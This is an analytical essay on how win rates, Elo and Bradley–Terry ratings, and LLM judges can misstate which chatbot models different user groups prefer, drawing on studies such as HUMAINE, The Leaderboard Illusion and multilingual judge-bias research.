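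They measured violations of transitivity in two ways. The first measure is the percentage of instructions on which a judge's three verdicts about three models don't fit any ranking, counting an average preference between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie. The second is the size of the violation. They predicted each preference from the other two with the Bradley–Terry formula, then calculated how far the actual preference was from the prediction. If transitivity requires a preference above 50%, a preference of 49% is therefore a much smaller violation than one of 0%.

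Xu and colleagues applied both measures to four sets of three models. The table gives the first measure, with and without the rule for ties.

| Models compared | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo, no tie rule | GPT-3.5-Turbo, no tie rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All clearly different | 3.98% | 21.37% | 0.25% | 1.12% |
| Best one clearly ahead, other two close | 5.96% | 22.48% | 1.24% | 0.25% |
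| Worst one clearly behind, other two close | 3.98% | 22.86% | 0.99% | 1.86% |
| All close | 8.45% | 20.87% | 2.86% | 1.99% |

With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, intransitivity was highest when all three models were close. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, the rate was about 21% to 23% regardless of which models were compared. On the second measure, GPT-4-Turbo scored 0.11 to 0.14 and GPT-3.5-Turbo scored about 0.26.

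In the last two columns, which leave out the tie rule, nearly all the remaining violations are outright cycles, and they occur on less than 3% of instructions. So most of the violations in the first two columns involve ties. For example, a judge may find A level with B and B level with C, but prefer A to C. Anyone who can't detect small differences would do the same, and it doesn't mean their preferences are circular.

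The order of the answers explains much of the rest. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, reversing the order changed at least one of the three verdicts on over 96% of instructions. When a judge picks whichever answer comes first, averaging the two orders produces a tie. When GPT-4-Turbo judged the three closely matched models, all three verdicts stayed the same after the reversal on 217 instructions, and only one of those was intransitive. Of the other 588 instructions, 67 were intransitive. Xu and colleagues conclude that order is not the only cause and that the judge's criteria may themselves be circular, but one case in 217 is weak evidence for this. Asking GPT-4-Turbo to reason before deciding made it less sensitive to order but raised the number of intransitive cases from 68 to 153.

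When the researchers averaged over all instructions, they found no cycles among the 20 models. A cycle appeared only when they simulated a procedure with only one judgment per pair, in a random order. Qwen1.5-72B then beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B.

The main results still departed from the Bradley–Terry model. GPT-4-Turbo won 50% of its comparisons with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68% of its comparisons with Claude 3 Opus. The model predicts that GPT-4-Turbo would also beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%.

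Such departures were enough to change the rankings. Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models in turn as the reference model, and only 20% of models kept the same position in all 20 rankings. On average, two rankings agreed on the positions of 61% of models. Matching exact positions is a demanding test, since one model that moves up a place pushes another down, but the results confirm that a ranking can depend on the reference model even without cycles.

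### The tournament remedy

Xu and colleagues propose a round-robin tournament that pairs every model with every other and uses a Bradley–Terry model to turn the results into ratings. They compared the resulting ranking with Chatbot Arena's.

| Method | Spearman correlation | Kendall correlation |
|---|---|---|
| One reference model | 81.4% | 63.2% |
| Tournament | 85.4% | 68.4% |
| One reference model, adjusted for answer length | 95.0% | 82.1% |
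| Tournament, adjusted for answer length | 96.4% | 86.3% |

The Kendall correlation between two rankings depends on how many pairs of models they put in opposite orders. Twenty models make 190 pairs. With the adjustment for length, the tournament ranking differed from Chatbot Arena's on 13 pairs, and the ranking based on a single reference model differed from it on 17. Adjusting for length had a larger effect than switching to a tournament, since it reduced the number for the single reference model from 35 to 17.

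A full tournament requires many match-ups, so the researchers also designed a shorter one that matches each new model with opponents of similar estimated strength. With the shorter version, adding a model to a leaderboard of 20 takes 5 match-ups instead of 19, and the rankings agreed with Chatbot Arena's almost as well as those from the full tournament.

A tournament makes a ranking less dependent on one opponent, but it can't create a ranking if a group's preferences don't form one. In the example with three factions, all three models would tie, just as they would in a group that was indifferent between them. The tournament ranking matches Chatbot Arena's ranking for its voters as a whole, but this doesn't show that it is right for any particular group.

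### Newer judges

Studies from 2026 generally find that outright cycles are uncommon, but the rates vary with the judge and the task. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, tested six small judges, including GPT-5.4 nano and mini, on 200 school reading texts and 200 student essays. The rate of outright cycles was 0.0% for every judge on both sets. Nearly all the violations were cases in which a judge rated A equal to B and B equal to C, but not A equal to C. These made up 4% to 14% of triples for five judges and 27% to 29% for the weakest, Gemma-3-4B.

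Brocai and Becker argue that such violations matter little for an overall ranking because they mostly involve texts of similar quality. When GPT-5.4 mini judged the reading texts in both orders, it gave the same verdict for 66% of pairs in the quarter closest in quality and 96% in the quarter furthest apart. Gemma-3-4B was far less consistent than GPT-5.4 nano but ranked the texts about as accurately. However, these were school texts rather than chatbot answers, and competing chatbots are often close in quality. Brocai and Becker expect close pairs to matter more for leaderboards of leading models.

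Other studies did find cycles. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four older judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. For coherence, cycles appeared in 0.8% to 4.1% of triples, depending on the judge. Across all the qualities they tested, 33% to 67% of documents had at least one cycle. The share of documents is much higher because eight summaries make 56 triples, any of which can be a cycle. Removing the cycles by reversing as few verdicts as possible did not reliably bring the rankings closer to human ones. For long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) reviews this research and concludes that intransitivity is common and gets worse with weaker judges.

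*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) finds that a language model's repeated choices can form cycles because they mix several consistent orderings. When a model judge simulates a rater from a user group, a cycle in its choices may therefore come from the model's own mix of orderings instead of a division within that group.

### How much this matters for groups

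Intransitivity is probably a smaller problem for group win rates than the choice of reference model or differences in consistency. It matters most when the models are close, as they often are when a developer compares a new version with the previous one. The four-point prediction error for GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus is larger than some published gaps between groups, including the 2.22 points in MaxMin-RLHF.

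None of these AI studies compared intransitivity between user groups, but there are good reasons to expect it to differ. A group defined by one shared taste, like the raters in MaxMin-RLHF who wanted friendly answers, is less likely to split into factions than a group defined by age or country. Topics may matter too, since *Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking* (2025) notes that model judges tend to be more intransitive on complex or subjective tasks. If one group asks more such questions, a model judge's verdicts for that group may fit a ranking less well.

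Choices can be less consistent without preferences being more circular. In the 2022 study *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, people with damage to part of the frontal lobe made less stable choices than other participants, but their choices still fitted a probabilistic model of transitivity.

Small groups will also show more false cycles. If three models are equally good and each pair gets its own set of votes, there are eight equally likely patterns of winners, and two of them are cycles, so an evaluator would find a cycle a quarter of the time by chance. When the models do differ, more votes make false cycles rarer, so a minority with few votes could look less transitive than the majority even if its preferences were just as transitive.

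An evaluator choosing between three models can check for a cycle by comparing all three pairs within each group, using the same mix of people and prompts for each pair. If the win rates show a clear cycle but stay within the limit that Regenwetter and colleagues use, factions or differences between topics could explain it, and separate results for each topic may show which. If the cycle remains within each topic, more votes won't reveal a best model for that group, because a majority would prefer another model to whichever one the developer picks.

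## Elo and Bradley–Terry ratings fitted for each group

A single reference model can distort a comparison between groups. A rating based on a model's results against many opponents depends less on any one opponent than a win rate does. Public leaderboards use such ratings, and HUMAINE extends the method to user groups. But a rating still depends on the whole pool of opponents, and it doesn't show how well a model serves a group.

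### The Elo update

The Elo system comes from chess. After each game the winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if the win was unexpected. Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Elo Uncovered*, set out the calculation for language models. It starts with the score that model A can expect against model B:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

After the game, A's rating changes:

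new rating = old rating + K × (S − E)

Here S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K limits how far one game can move a rating. In chess, K is commonly 32 for novices and 16 for experienced players.

Suppose A has a rating of 1400, B has 1500 and K is 32. A's expected score is 0.36. If A wins, it gains 32 × 0.64 = 20.5 points and B loses the same number, leaving them at 1420.5 and 1479.5. If A loses, it loses 11.5 points.

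The formula for E is the Bradley–Terry formula on another scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. One unit of Bradley–Terry strength is about 174 points, and a 60% win rate corresponds to a lead of 70 points.

Because each Elo update starts from the current ratings, the order of the games matters. Suppose A and B both start at 1400 and beat each other once. If A wins first, it rises to 1416, but B then gains 17.5 points for beating a higher-rated opponent and finishes 2.9 points ahead. If B wins first, A finishes ahead by the same margin. Favouring the most recent winner makes sense for chess players, who improve and decline, but not for a fixed version of a language model.

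Boubdir and colleagues tested how much the order of games affects Elo ratings by simulating 1,000 games between two models, then shuffling the same results and recalculating the ratings. When one model won at least 60% of the games, the order made little difference. When it won 51%, the two ratings kept crossing, and a larger K made this worse. They advise averaging the ratings over at least 100 shuffles.

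Averaging didn't always produce the right ranking. In one simulation, A beat B 75% of the time, B beat C 51% of the time, and A never met C. With K set to 1, C finished 19 points above B even after 100 shuffles, probably because B had often lost to A and the ratings moved too slowly to reflect A's strength. With K at 16, B finished 8 points above C. An analyst who calculated Elo ratings from a small group's votes could therefore reverse the ranking of two close models by choosing a different K.

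### Fitting all the results at once

A Bradley–Terry fit avoids the problem by using every result together. It finds the strengths that make the observed results most probable, which means maximising this sum over all ordered pairs of models:

sum of (number of times i beat j) × ln P(i beats j)

The Bradley–Terry fit uses only the win totals for each pair of models, so the order of the votes doesn't affect the ratings. At the best fit, each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number.

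| Pair | Actual wins | Wins predicted by the fit |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60 | 60.9 |
| B over C | 70 | 70.9 |
| A over C | 80 | 79.1 |

The fitted strengths are 1.33 for A, 0.89 for B and 0 for C. Every prediction is off by 0.9 games, but the predicted totals match the actual totals of 140 wins for A, 110 for B and 50 for C. The fit also accounts for opponents' strength, so a model can't get a high rating just by playing weak ones.

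*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a critical study of Chatbot Arena, explains that a Bradley–Terry fit has no unique, finite answer if the models fall into two sets that were never compared with each other, or if one set won every comparison with the other. Either case is unlikely across millions of votes but quite possible within a small group. For example, if nobody in the group ever voted for a particular model, its fitted strength is minus infinity.

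Chatbot Arena began with Elo and later switched to Bradley–Terry, so the instability that Boubdir and colleagues found doesn't affect its current scores. Arena's *FAQ* describes the present system as Bradley–Terry. Many people still call the scores "Elo", understandably, because analysts often convert fitted strengths to the Elo scale, as Xu and colleagues did for their tournament.

### Identical ratings, unequal service

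An analyst can fit a separate set of ratings to each group's votes. Comparisons determine only the differences between a group's ratings, so analysts usually set each group's average rating to zero. In the following example, every model is worth two units less to group H than to group G.

| Model | Worth to G | Worth to H | Rating in G | Rating in H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | +1 | +1 |
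| B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The ratings are the same in both groups, so a company comparing them would find no sign that H was worse off, whichever model it offered. The centring does not cause this, because members of G and H would also cast the same votes.

Group ratings show which models each group prefers. If A were first in G and third in H, the company would know that a single choice can't suit both. The distances between ratings are less reliable, because a group that chooses less consistently will have ratings that are closer together. This doesn't change their order, so comparing ranks between groups is safer than comparing ratings.

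### HUMAINE

HUMAINE compares ranks in this way. Petrova and colleagues tested 28 models and collected 119,890 judgments from 23,404 participants. Each comparison involved five judgments, so there were about 24,000 comparisons. The 22 groups consist of three age bands and four ethnic categories in each country, plus three political affiliations in the United States and five in Britain. Participants earned £9 an hour and typically took about 15 minutes. A language model screened messages for carelessness, and the researchers removed anyone who received three warnings, less than 1.6% of the sample.

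Petrova and colleagues sent each participant's messages to both models because separate conversations could become too different to compare fairly. But a follow-up question about one model's answer may make little sense as a reply to the other's.

An algorithm called TrueSkill chose the pairs of models in HUMAINE. It estimates each model's skill and the uncertainty of that estimate, then picks the match-ups whose outcomes are hardest to predict. This gets more information from each vote, but models mostly meet opponents of similar strength, which pulls their raw win rates towards 50%. Each of the 22 groups also had its own tournament, so the same model could face different opponents in different groups. Raw win rates are therefore a poor basis for comparing groups, and the analysis needs ratings that adjust for the strength of each model's opponents.

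To produce them, Petrova and colleagues fitted one statistical model to all the votes. Write η for the first AI model's advantage over the second in the eyes of a particular rater. The probabilities of the three outcomes are:

P(win) = e^η / Z, P(tie) = ν / Z, P(loss) = e^(−η) / Z, where Z = e^η + e^(−η) + ν

The number ν sets how common ties are. For example, if η is 0.3 and ν is 0.25, the first model wins 57.7% of the time, ties 10.7% and loses 31.6%.

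The advantage η combines the difference between the models' overall strengths with the difference between their adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. The overall strengths sum to zero across all 28 models. A rater in three groups gets the sum of three adjustments, scaled down to stay comparable to a single one. Having separate adjustments makes it possible to estimate, for instance, whether young Democrats like a model because they are young or because they are Democrats. But there is no term for combinations of groups, so the analysis would miss a preference found only among young Democrats.

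HUMAINE estimates the tie parameter ν separately for each of the five questions but not for each group. Older participants tied more often, and the statistical model can reproduce this only by estimating weaker preferences between language models for them. Their preferences may have been weaker, but the estimate follows from the assumption that ν is the same for every group.

A model's published score is the number of points it would be expected to get from playing each of the other 27 once, with half a point for a tie. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28. The average score across the 28 models is always 13.5, even for a group that dislikes all of them.

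### What HUMAINE found about groups

Petrova and colleagues measured disagreement by averaging the absolute differences between each model's rank within a group and its overall rank.

| Groups defined by | Average shift in rank |
|---|---|
| Age | 2.8 places |
| Politics | 1.5 places |
| Ethnicity | 1.3 places |

The effect of age is clearest for Mistral's Magistral Medium. In the United States, it ranked first among people aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it ranked second and tenth, respectively. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better among older people, ranking first with them in both countries.

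Some of this movement is noise, because many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate and a small change in strength can move them several places. But the groups had broadly similar numbers of comparisons, from 1,848 to 2,636, so noise alone is unlikely to explain why age shifted ranks about twice as much as ethnicity did.

The rise in ties with age, from 9.7% to 12.5% on the overall verdict, varied by question. Ties on task performance rose from 32% among the youngest participants to 39% among the oldest, while ties on communication style stayed between 17% and 20% at all ages. Older participants could evidently tell the models' styles apart but had more trouble saying which was more useful.

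Petrova and colleagues think ordinary conversations seldom bring out trust, ethics and safety, which would explain why 65% of verdicts on these qualities were ties, compared with 10% overall. More than 70% of the conversations were requests for information, and the most common subject was health. A group's rating for trust therefore depends on the third or so of its votes that weren't ties, which probably came from conversations where something unusual happened.

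For the overall leaderboard, the researchers weighted each group's adjustment by its share of the population, using census data for the two countries. This corrects for a sample that deliberately contained similar numbers from each group. It also means the overall ranking mostly reflects the largest groups, so anyone interested in a small group has to look at that group's own ranking.

All three authors work for Prolific, which also recruited the participants. Prolific makes its money by recruiting people for studies like this one, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that evaluations need carefully recruited samples. The researchers have published the votes, so others can check the analysis, but nobody can tell from the votes how Prolific's members differ from other people. For example, someone over 55 who does paid online studies is probably more at ease with chatbots than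 most people of that age.

### How partial pooling can hide a small group

With 28 models there are 378 possible pairs, so HUMAINE's smallest group supplied only about five comparisons per pair. Separate ratings for each group would be very noisy. Petrova and colleagues instead used partial pooling, which moves each group's estimate towards the overall one. The estimate moves further when the group has less data or when groups generally seem alike.

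In the simplest version, the estimate for a group is its own departure from the average multiplied by a weight:

weight = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here τ is how much groups typically differ from the average, and s is the standard error of this group's own estimate. Suppose a model wins 50% of its comparisons overall and 60% in each of two groups, one large and one small, and τ is 0.2 on the log-odds scale.

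| | Large group | Small group |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons involving the model | 1,000 | 50 |
| The group's own departure, in log-odds | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Weight | 91% | 32% |
| Pooled departure, in log-odds | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Pooled win rate | 59% | 53% |

The caution is reasonable, because 50 comparisons can easily give 60% by chance. If most groups are alike, pooled estimates will be more accurate on average. But if the small group really does prefer the model 60% of the time, pooling nearly removes that preference from the results, while the same preference in the large group is still visible. An analyst would be most likely to miss unequal treatment in the smallest minorities. SharedRep-RLHF involves a related trade-off, since learning from everyone's data helped its smallest minority and hurt larger ones.

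HUMAINE starts with a prior that favours small differences between groups, with τ expected to be about 0.08. An adjustment of that size would change a model's win rate against an equal opponent by about two percentage points. The estimate of τ changes once the votes are included. Because HUMAINE estimates τ separately for age, ethnicity and politics, it may also shrink the differences between ethnic groups more than those between age groups, which would exaggerate the contrast between 1.3 and 2.8 places.

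HUMAINE reduces the danger by recruiting similar numbers from each group, so no group's estimates shrink much more than another's. A study that just divides its existing users into groups lacks this protection, but it could publish each group's unpooled results, with margins of error, next to the pooled ones. A reader who saw 60% ± 14 beside a pooled estimate of 53% would know that the small group might be quite different from everyone else.

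### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

HUMAINE paid its participants and controlled which models they saw. Most published ratings come from open websites, where developers decide which models to enter. Singh and colleagues examined about two million votes on 243 models from Chatbot Arena. Most of the team works at Cohere, which had entered its own models on the site and suspected they were appearing too rarely.

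*The Leaderboard Illusion* objects mainly that developers could test many unreleased versions privately and publish only one. It counts 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4's release in 2025, and 10 from Google. These attributions come from asking the anonymous models who had made them, which isn't fully reliable. The abstract of the conference version attributes the 27 only to "one provider".

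Testing many versions raises the published score partly through luck, since the highest of several noisy scores is usually too high. To show this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models ranked between them.

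Arena, as the site is now called, replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap. They do, and a 17-point gap predicts a win rate of only 52.4%. But the overlap doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer who publishes the higher of two scores gains from the noise whether or not the difference is significant.

The size of the gain is also in dispute. Singh and colleagues report two inconsistent figures from their simulations, about 100 points for 10 versions and about 50 for 20. Arena objects that the simulated gain depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions would differ. Arena estimates that testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes adds about 11 points, and that the effect disappears as new votes arrive.

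A rough calculation supports Arena's figure for the effect of luck alone. A score from 3,000 votes against equal opponents has a standard error of about 6 points, and the best of 50 identical models would on average score about 14 points too high. Any larger gain would have to come from real differences between versions. Arena regards such gains as a benefit, since testing helps developers find their best model. But the version that Arena's voters like best may not be the best for people who never visit the site. The programmer Simon Willison criticised Arena for stressing in its first reply that only the released model's score appears, while ignoring the incentive to try dozens of versions and hide the rest.

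### Unequal sampling and retired models

Singh and colleagues also found that Arena showed some models far more often than others. A model from Google or OpenAI took part in as many as 34% of the votes on its busiest day, while the highest figure for the start-up Reka was 3.3%. Unequal sampling doesn't by itself bias a Bradley–Terry rating, though it makes the ratings of rarely shown models less precise. It may matter more for training, because developers can collect the prompts that people send to their models.

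To estimate how much those prompts help, the researchers trained three versions of one model, with 0%, 30% or 70% of the training data coming from Arena. On a set of Arena-style prompts, with a language model as judge, the win rate against Llama 3.1 8B was 23.5% with no Arena data, 42.7% with 30% and 49.9% with 70%. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly. Arena points out that no humans voted in this test, but the result still suggests that developers can raise a model's appeal to one population of users without making it more capable, and other groups may not benefit.

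Finally, Singh and colleagues criticized how Arena withdrew models. The site officially listed 47 as retired, but they counted 205 that had almost stopped appearing. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, they gradually changed which task was more common and withdrew one model halfway through. The final ranking differed from the one produced when all four stayed. In another simulation, with seven models of known strength, the fit recovered the correct order when every pair met, but misplaced four of the models when only some pairs did. These simulations show that such errors are possible, but they don't measure the error in Arena's actual ranking. A small group's ratings are more vulnerable to both problems because its votes cover fewer pairs.

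Arena has accepted some of the criticism. Under the rules it published in April 2026 as *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, it lists retired models publicly and marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version. It normally shows public models equally often, with exceptions such as new and leading models, and reweights the votes to offset any imbalance. But reweighting doesn't add new votes, so a retired model's rating is still based on old prompts.

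Arena did not adopt the recommendation to publish every private score. Under its current rules, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, developers may still test several versions at once and receive the results privately. They may also withdraw an unreleased model during testing.

### Near-copies and the pool of opponents

Even when nobody manipulates a leaderboard and its pairs are sampled evenly, its ranking depends on which models it includes. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* notes that duplicating a model can change a Bradley–Terry ranking, and that a model which beats every other model need not come first. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time and C 55% of the time, while B beats C 80% of the time. If every pair meets equally often, the fit ranks the models by their average win rates, so B comes first with 60% to A's 57.5%, although A beats both other models. Adding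 an identical copy of B, which beats B half the time, puts A first with 58.3% to B's 56.7%.

| Model | Average win rate | Average win rate after adding a copy of A |
|---|---|---|
| A | 57.5% | 55.0% |
| B | 60.0% | 53.3% |
| C | 32.5% | 36.7% |

B starts in first place although A beats it, because B wins so heavily against C. Adding an exact copy of A gives B another difficult opponent and moves A into first place. Adding a copy of C instead would increase B's lead. None of this would happen if the Bradley–Terry formula described the votes exactly, since a copy would add no new information. But real votes depart from the formula, and developers often release several similar models.

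Even when the formula holds, comparisons between groups have a further weakness, because they depend on which models are included. In the earlier example, A was rated +1 in both G and H. If we add a model D that is worth 2 to G and 4 to H, the average worth of the models stays at 2 for G but rises from 0 to 1 for H. A's rating therefore stays at +1 in G but falls to 0 in H. A reader comparing these ratings would conclude that A suits G better, although neither A nor anyone's opinion of it has changed.

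Anyone publishing group ratings can guard against this by comparing models' leads over each other instead. A's lead over B is 1 in both groups, with or without D. They can also refit the ratings with each developer's models removed in turn. If a group's top-rated model changes when one developer's models are left out, the ranking depends partly on how many models that developer released.

### Public rankings in late 2026

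The leading models' scores are now so close that small differences between groups could change their order. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese report on Arena's weekly rankings, lists them for 16–22 November.

| Model | Place | Score | Predicted win rate of the first-placed model against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1 | 1527 | — |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2 | 1520 | 51.0% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 3 | 1513 | 52.0% |
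| Muse Wonder | 4 | 1511 | 52.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 7 | 1503 | 53.4% |

Seventh and tenth place are two points apart, so the model in seventh is predicted to beat the one in tenth 50.3% of the time. A group that rated Claude Fable 5.2 just 25 points higher relative to the Gemini models than the average voter does would rank it above all of them. Its win rate against each of them would change by less than four percentage points.

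Arena can't easily say which groups those are, because its voters are anonymous. Analysts can divide the votes by features of the conversation, such as the language of the prompt, but not by a voter's age or politics. Arena could add terms for groups of voters to the Bradley–Terry fit if it asked people who they were. It has already added terms to correct for two biases. Since May 2026, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site has counted votes from ordinary chats that it converts into comparisons partway through. In these votes, people favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been talking to, so Arena added a term for each.

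The site's ranking of AI agents, which started in June 2026, also uses evidence other than votes, such as whether people downloaded the files an agent made or had to ask again. Unlike a rating, the share of people who download a finished file has a natural zero, so it would show if older users downloaded fewer files from every agent. That difference might only mean that they had asked for different things.

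## Model judges and simulated group members

Arena's voters are anonymous, and learning what HUMAINE's 22 groups preferred required paying thousands of people. Many evaluators replace human voters with a language model, which they use either as a general judge or as a simulated rater for each group. A general judge picks the better answer without being told who asked the question. A simulated rater is told to choose as a member of a given group would.

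### How a general judge creates a gap

A general judge can't detect differences in taste between groups. If two groups send the same prompts and get the same answers, the judge compares the same pairs for both, so their win rates will be about the same even if one group prefers the tested model and the other prefers the reference model. In MaxMin-RLHF, some raters wanted friendly answers and others wanted unfriendly ones, and no general judge could have matched both preferences.

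The judge can also report a gap that doesn't exist, if it makes more mistakes on one group's prompts. Write w for the true win rate, the share of comparisons in which the group's own members would prefer the tested model, and e for the share in which the judge picks the answer they wouldn't. If the judge's mistakes are equally likely in both directions:

observed win rate = w(1 − e) + (1 − w)e

The first term is the wins that the judge gets right, and the second is the losses that it mistakes for wins.

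| True win rate | Judge errs 10% of the time | Judge errs 30% of the time | Judge guesses (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 66% | 58% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 34% | 42% | 50% |

Judge errors pull a win rate towards 50%, as careless clicks do, even when the group's members have clear preferences. If both groups prefer the tested model 70% of the time, and the judge errs on 10% of G's comparisons and 30% of H's, the measured win rates show an 8-point gap in G's favour. If both groups prefer it only 30% of the time, the same error rates produce an 8-point gap in H's favour.

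### When the errors favour one model

Judges often lean in one direction. Write a for the chance that the judge errs when the group prefers the tested model, and b for the chance that it errs when the group prefers the reference model. Then:

observed win rate = w(1 − a) + (1 − w)b

In the next table, the two models are evenly matched in both groups.

| | Group G | Group H |
|---|---|---|
| True win rate | 50% | 50% |
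| Error rate when members prefer the tested model (a) | 0% | 20% |
| Error rate when members prefer the reference model (b) | 20% | 0% |
| Judge's agreement with members | 90% | 90% |
| Observed win rate | 60% | 40% |

The judge agrees with each group 90% of the time, which most evaluators would consider excellent, yet it produces a 20-point gap between groups that don't differ. A judge this accurate could also hide a real gap. If the true win rates were 60% in G and 40% in H, mistakes on 10% of comparisons in each group could bring both to 50%.

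Evaluators often publish only one agreement figure for all users, which is even less informative. If a minority makes up a tenth of the data, a judge that agrees with 94% of the majority's choices and 54% of the minority's has an overall agreement of 90%, even though its agreement with the minority is barely better than chance.

### Order, length and self-preference

Many judges favour an answer because of where it appears. Suppose a judge picks the first answer on 30% of comparisons regardless of content, and is right about the rest. If the order is randomised, those 30% split evenly between the two models, so a true win rate of 70% becomes 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 50% = 64%. Randomising the order therefore keeps the bias from favouring either model, but the bias still pulls the win rate towards 50%. If the judge relies more on order when it is less accurate on a group's questions, that group's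 win rate will be pulled further towards 50%.

Answer length also commonly influences model judges. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, compared four model judges with 102 researchers who had voted on 12,249 pairs of AI answers to scientific questions. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. When an answer's advantage in length grew by one standard deviation, the researchers became 1.2 percentage points less likely to choose it, a change too small to distinguish from zero. Two of the judges, Gemma and Qwen, strongly favored longer answers. Length had almost no effect on Skywork, the only judge trained specifically to score answers, but a one-standard-deviation increase in an answer's advantage in citations made Skywork 12.8 points less likely to choose it, compared with 3.5 points for the researchers.

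A model judge's preference for long answers is a mistake only if the group doesn't share it. In the PRISM-X experiment, people favoured longer conversations, and GPT-4o favoured length to a similar degree when Kirk and colleagues used it to simulate them. A gap in win rates between groups can arise if the tested model writes longer answers on one group's usual topics and the judge favours the extra text more than the group does.

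Judges may also favour their own writing. In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models judge their own and one another's answers on the Arena Hard benchmark. GLM-4-Flash scored its own answers 90% higher than the other judges did on average, while GPT-4o scored its own 38% lower. These figures compare judges with one another, not with people, so GPT-4o may have scored its own answers too low or the other judges may have scored them too high.

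Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that in a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, greater capability did not reduce judges' self-preference and sometimes increased it.

If the judge is related to the tested model, self-preference will raise that model's win rate in every group, but not by the same number of points. Suppose the judge wrongly gives the tested model a fifth of the comparisons that model should have lost. True win rates of 60% in one group and 40% in another become 68% and 52%, which shrinks the gap from 20 points to 16. The simplest precaution is to choose a judge from a company that made neither of the models being compared.

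### Judging in other languages

A judge's errors can affect user groups unequally if its accuracy varies by language. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, measured judges' accuracy with a multiple-choice exam that professionals had translated from English into 14 other languages. For each question, they paired the correct answer with a wrong one and asked the judge which was better. They used the same 11,478 questions in every language, so harder questions in one language couldn't explain differences in accuracy. The seven judges included GPT-5.1, three general open models, a model built for multilingual use and two models trained specifically as judges.

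When both answers were in the same language, the judges were most accurate in European languages, less accurate in Asian ones and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba. Llama 3.3 70B and the smaller of two Qwen models performed close to chance in both African languages. By the formula above, a judge performing at chance gives any model a win rate of about 50%, so a group of Yoruba speakers would appear indifferent to a model they strongly preferred.

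The judges did better in Italian than in Japanese or Chinese, which both have more text online, so the amount of online text doesn't fully explain the differences between languages. Zhou and colleagues suggest that similarity to English may matter. The difference in accuracy between English and other languages was smallest in mathematics and engineering and largest in psychology, business and economics. Testing a judge only on mathematics questions could therefore make it look fairer between languages than it would be on everyday advice.

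Zhou and colleagues then had judges compare an English answer with one in another language. They measured the preference for English as the judge's accuracy when the correct answer was in English, minus its accuracy when the correct answer was in the other language. When the question was in English, most judges favoured the English answer. When the question was in the other language, Aya Expanse, the model built for multilingual use, almost always leaned towards English, while M-Prometheus, a multilingual judge, almost always leaned towards that other language. For other judges, the direction depended on the language.

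This directional bias would matter if one chatbot answered a Swahili question in Swahili and the other answered it in English. Suppose the tested model answers in Swahili and gives the better answer half the time. If the judge is right 90% of the time when the English answer is better but only 70% of the time when the Swahili answer is better, the tested model's win rate will be 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 10% = 40%. An evaluator would conclude that Swahili speakers prefer the other model, though many of them might not want an answer in English.

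One explanation is that judges just prefer familiar text. To test this, Zhou and colleagues measured each answer's perplexity, which is higher when a text is less predictable to a model. Judges tended to prefer the answer with lower perplexity, but the correlation was only about −0.3 to −0.4. Perplexity and the answers' language together predicted the judge's choices better than perplexity alone, especially for Yoruba and much less for Chinese. They acknowledge that some of this improvement may come from imprecise measures of perplexity. Still, the result suggests that rewriting Yoruba answers more fluently wouldn't remove the whole bias.

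Exam questions have correct answers, so the judges' errors are easy to count, but those errors are weak evidence of how well a judge predicts users' tastes. A judge that is accurate in French could still misjudge how formal French speakers want a chatbot to be, so these results cover only part of the error that affects a win rate.

### Accents and dialects

Groups can differ in how they speak the same language. Zhou and colleagues review earlier research, including a study of dialects, on judges that score answers one at a time. That research found lower scores for text in languages with less training data. Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence on speech in *The Voice Behind the Words*. They cloned voices with six English accents, one male and one female for each, and had every voice ask the same 40 questions, with and without hesitations. Three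 AI models that process speech directly produced 2,880 answers.

A Gemini 3 Flash judge then compared the written answers without being told whose voice had prompted each one. In this unusual kind of win rate, both answers come from the same model and reply to the same question, spoken in different accents. No reference model is needed, because the judge directly compares the answers that two groups received.

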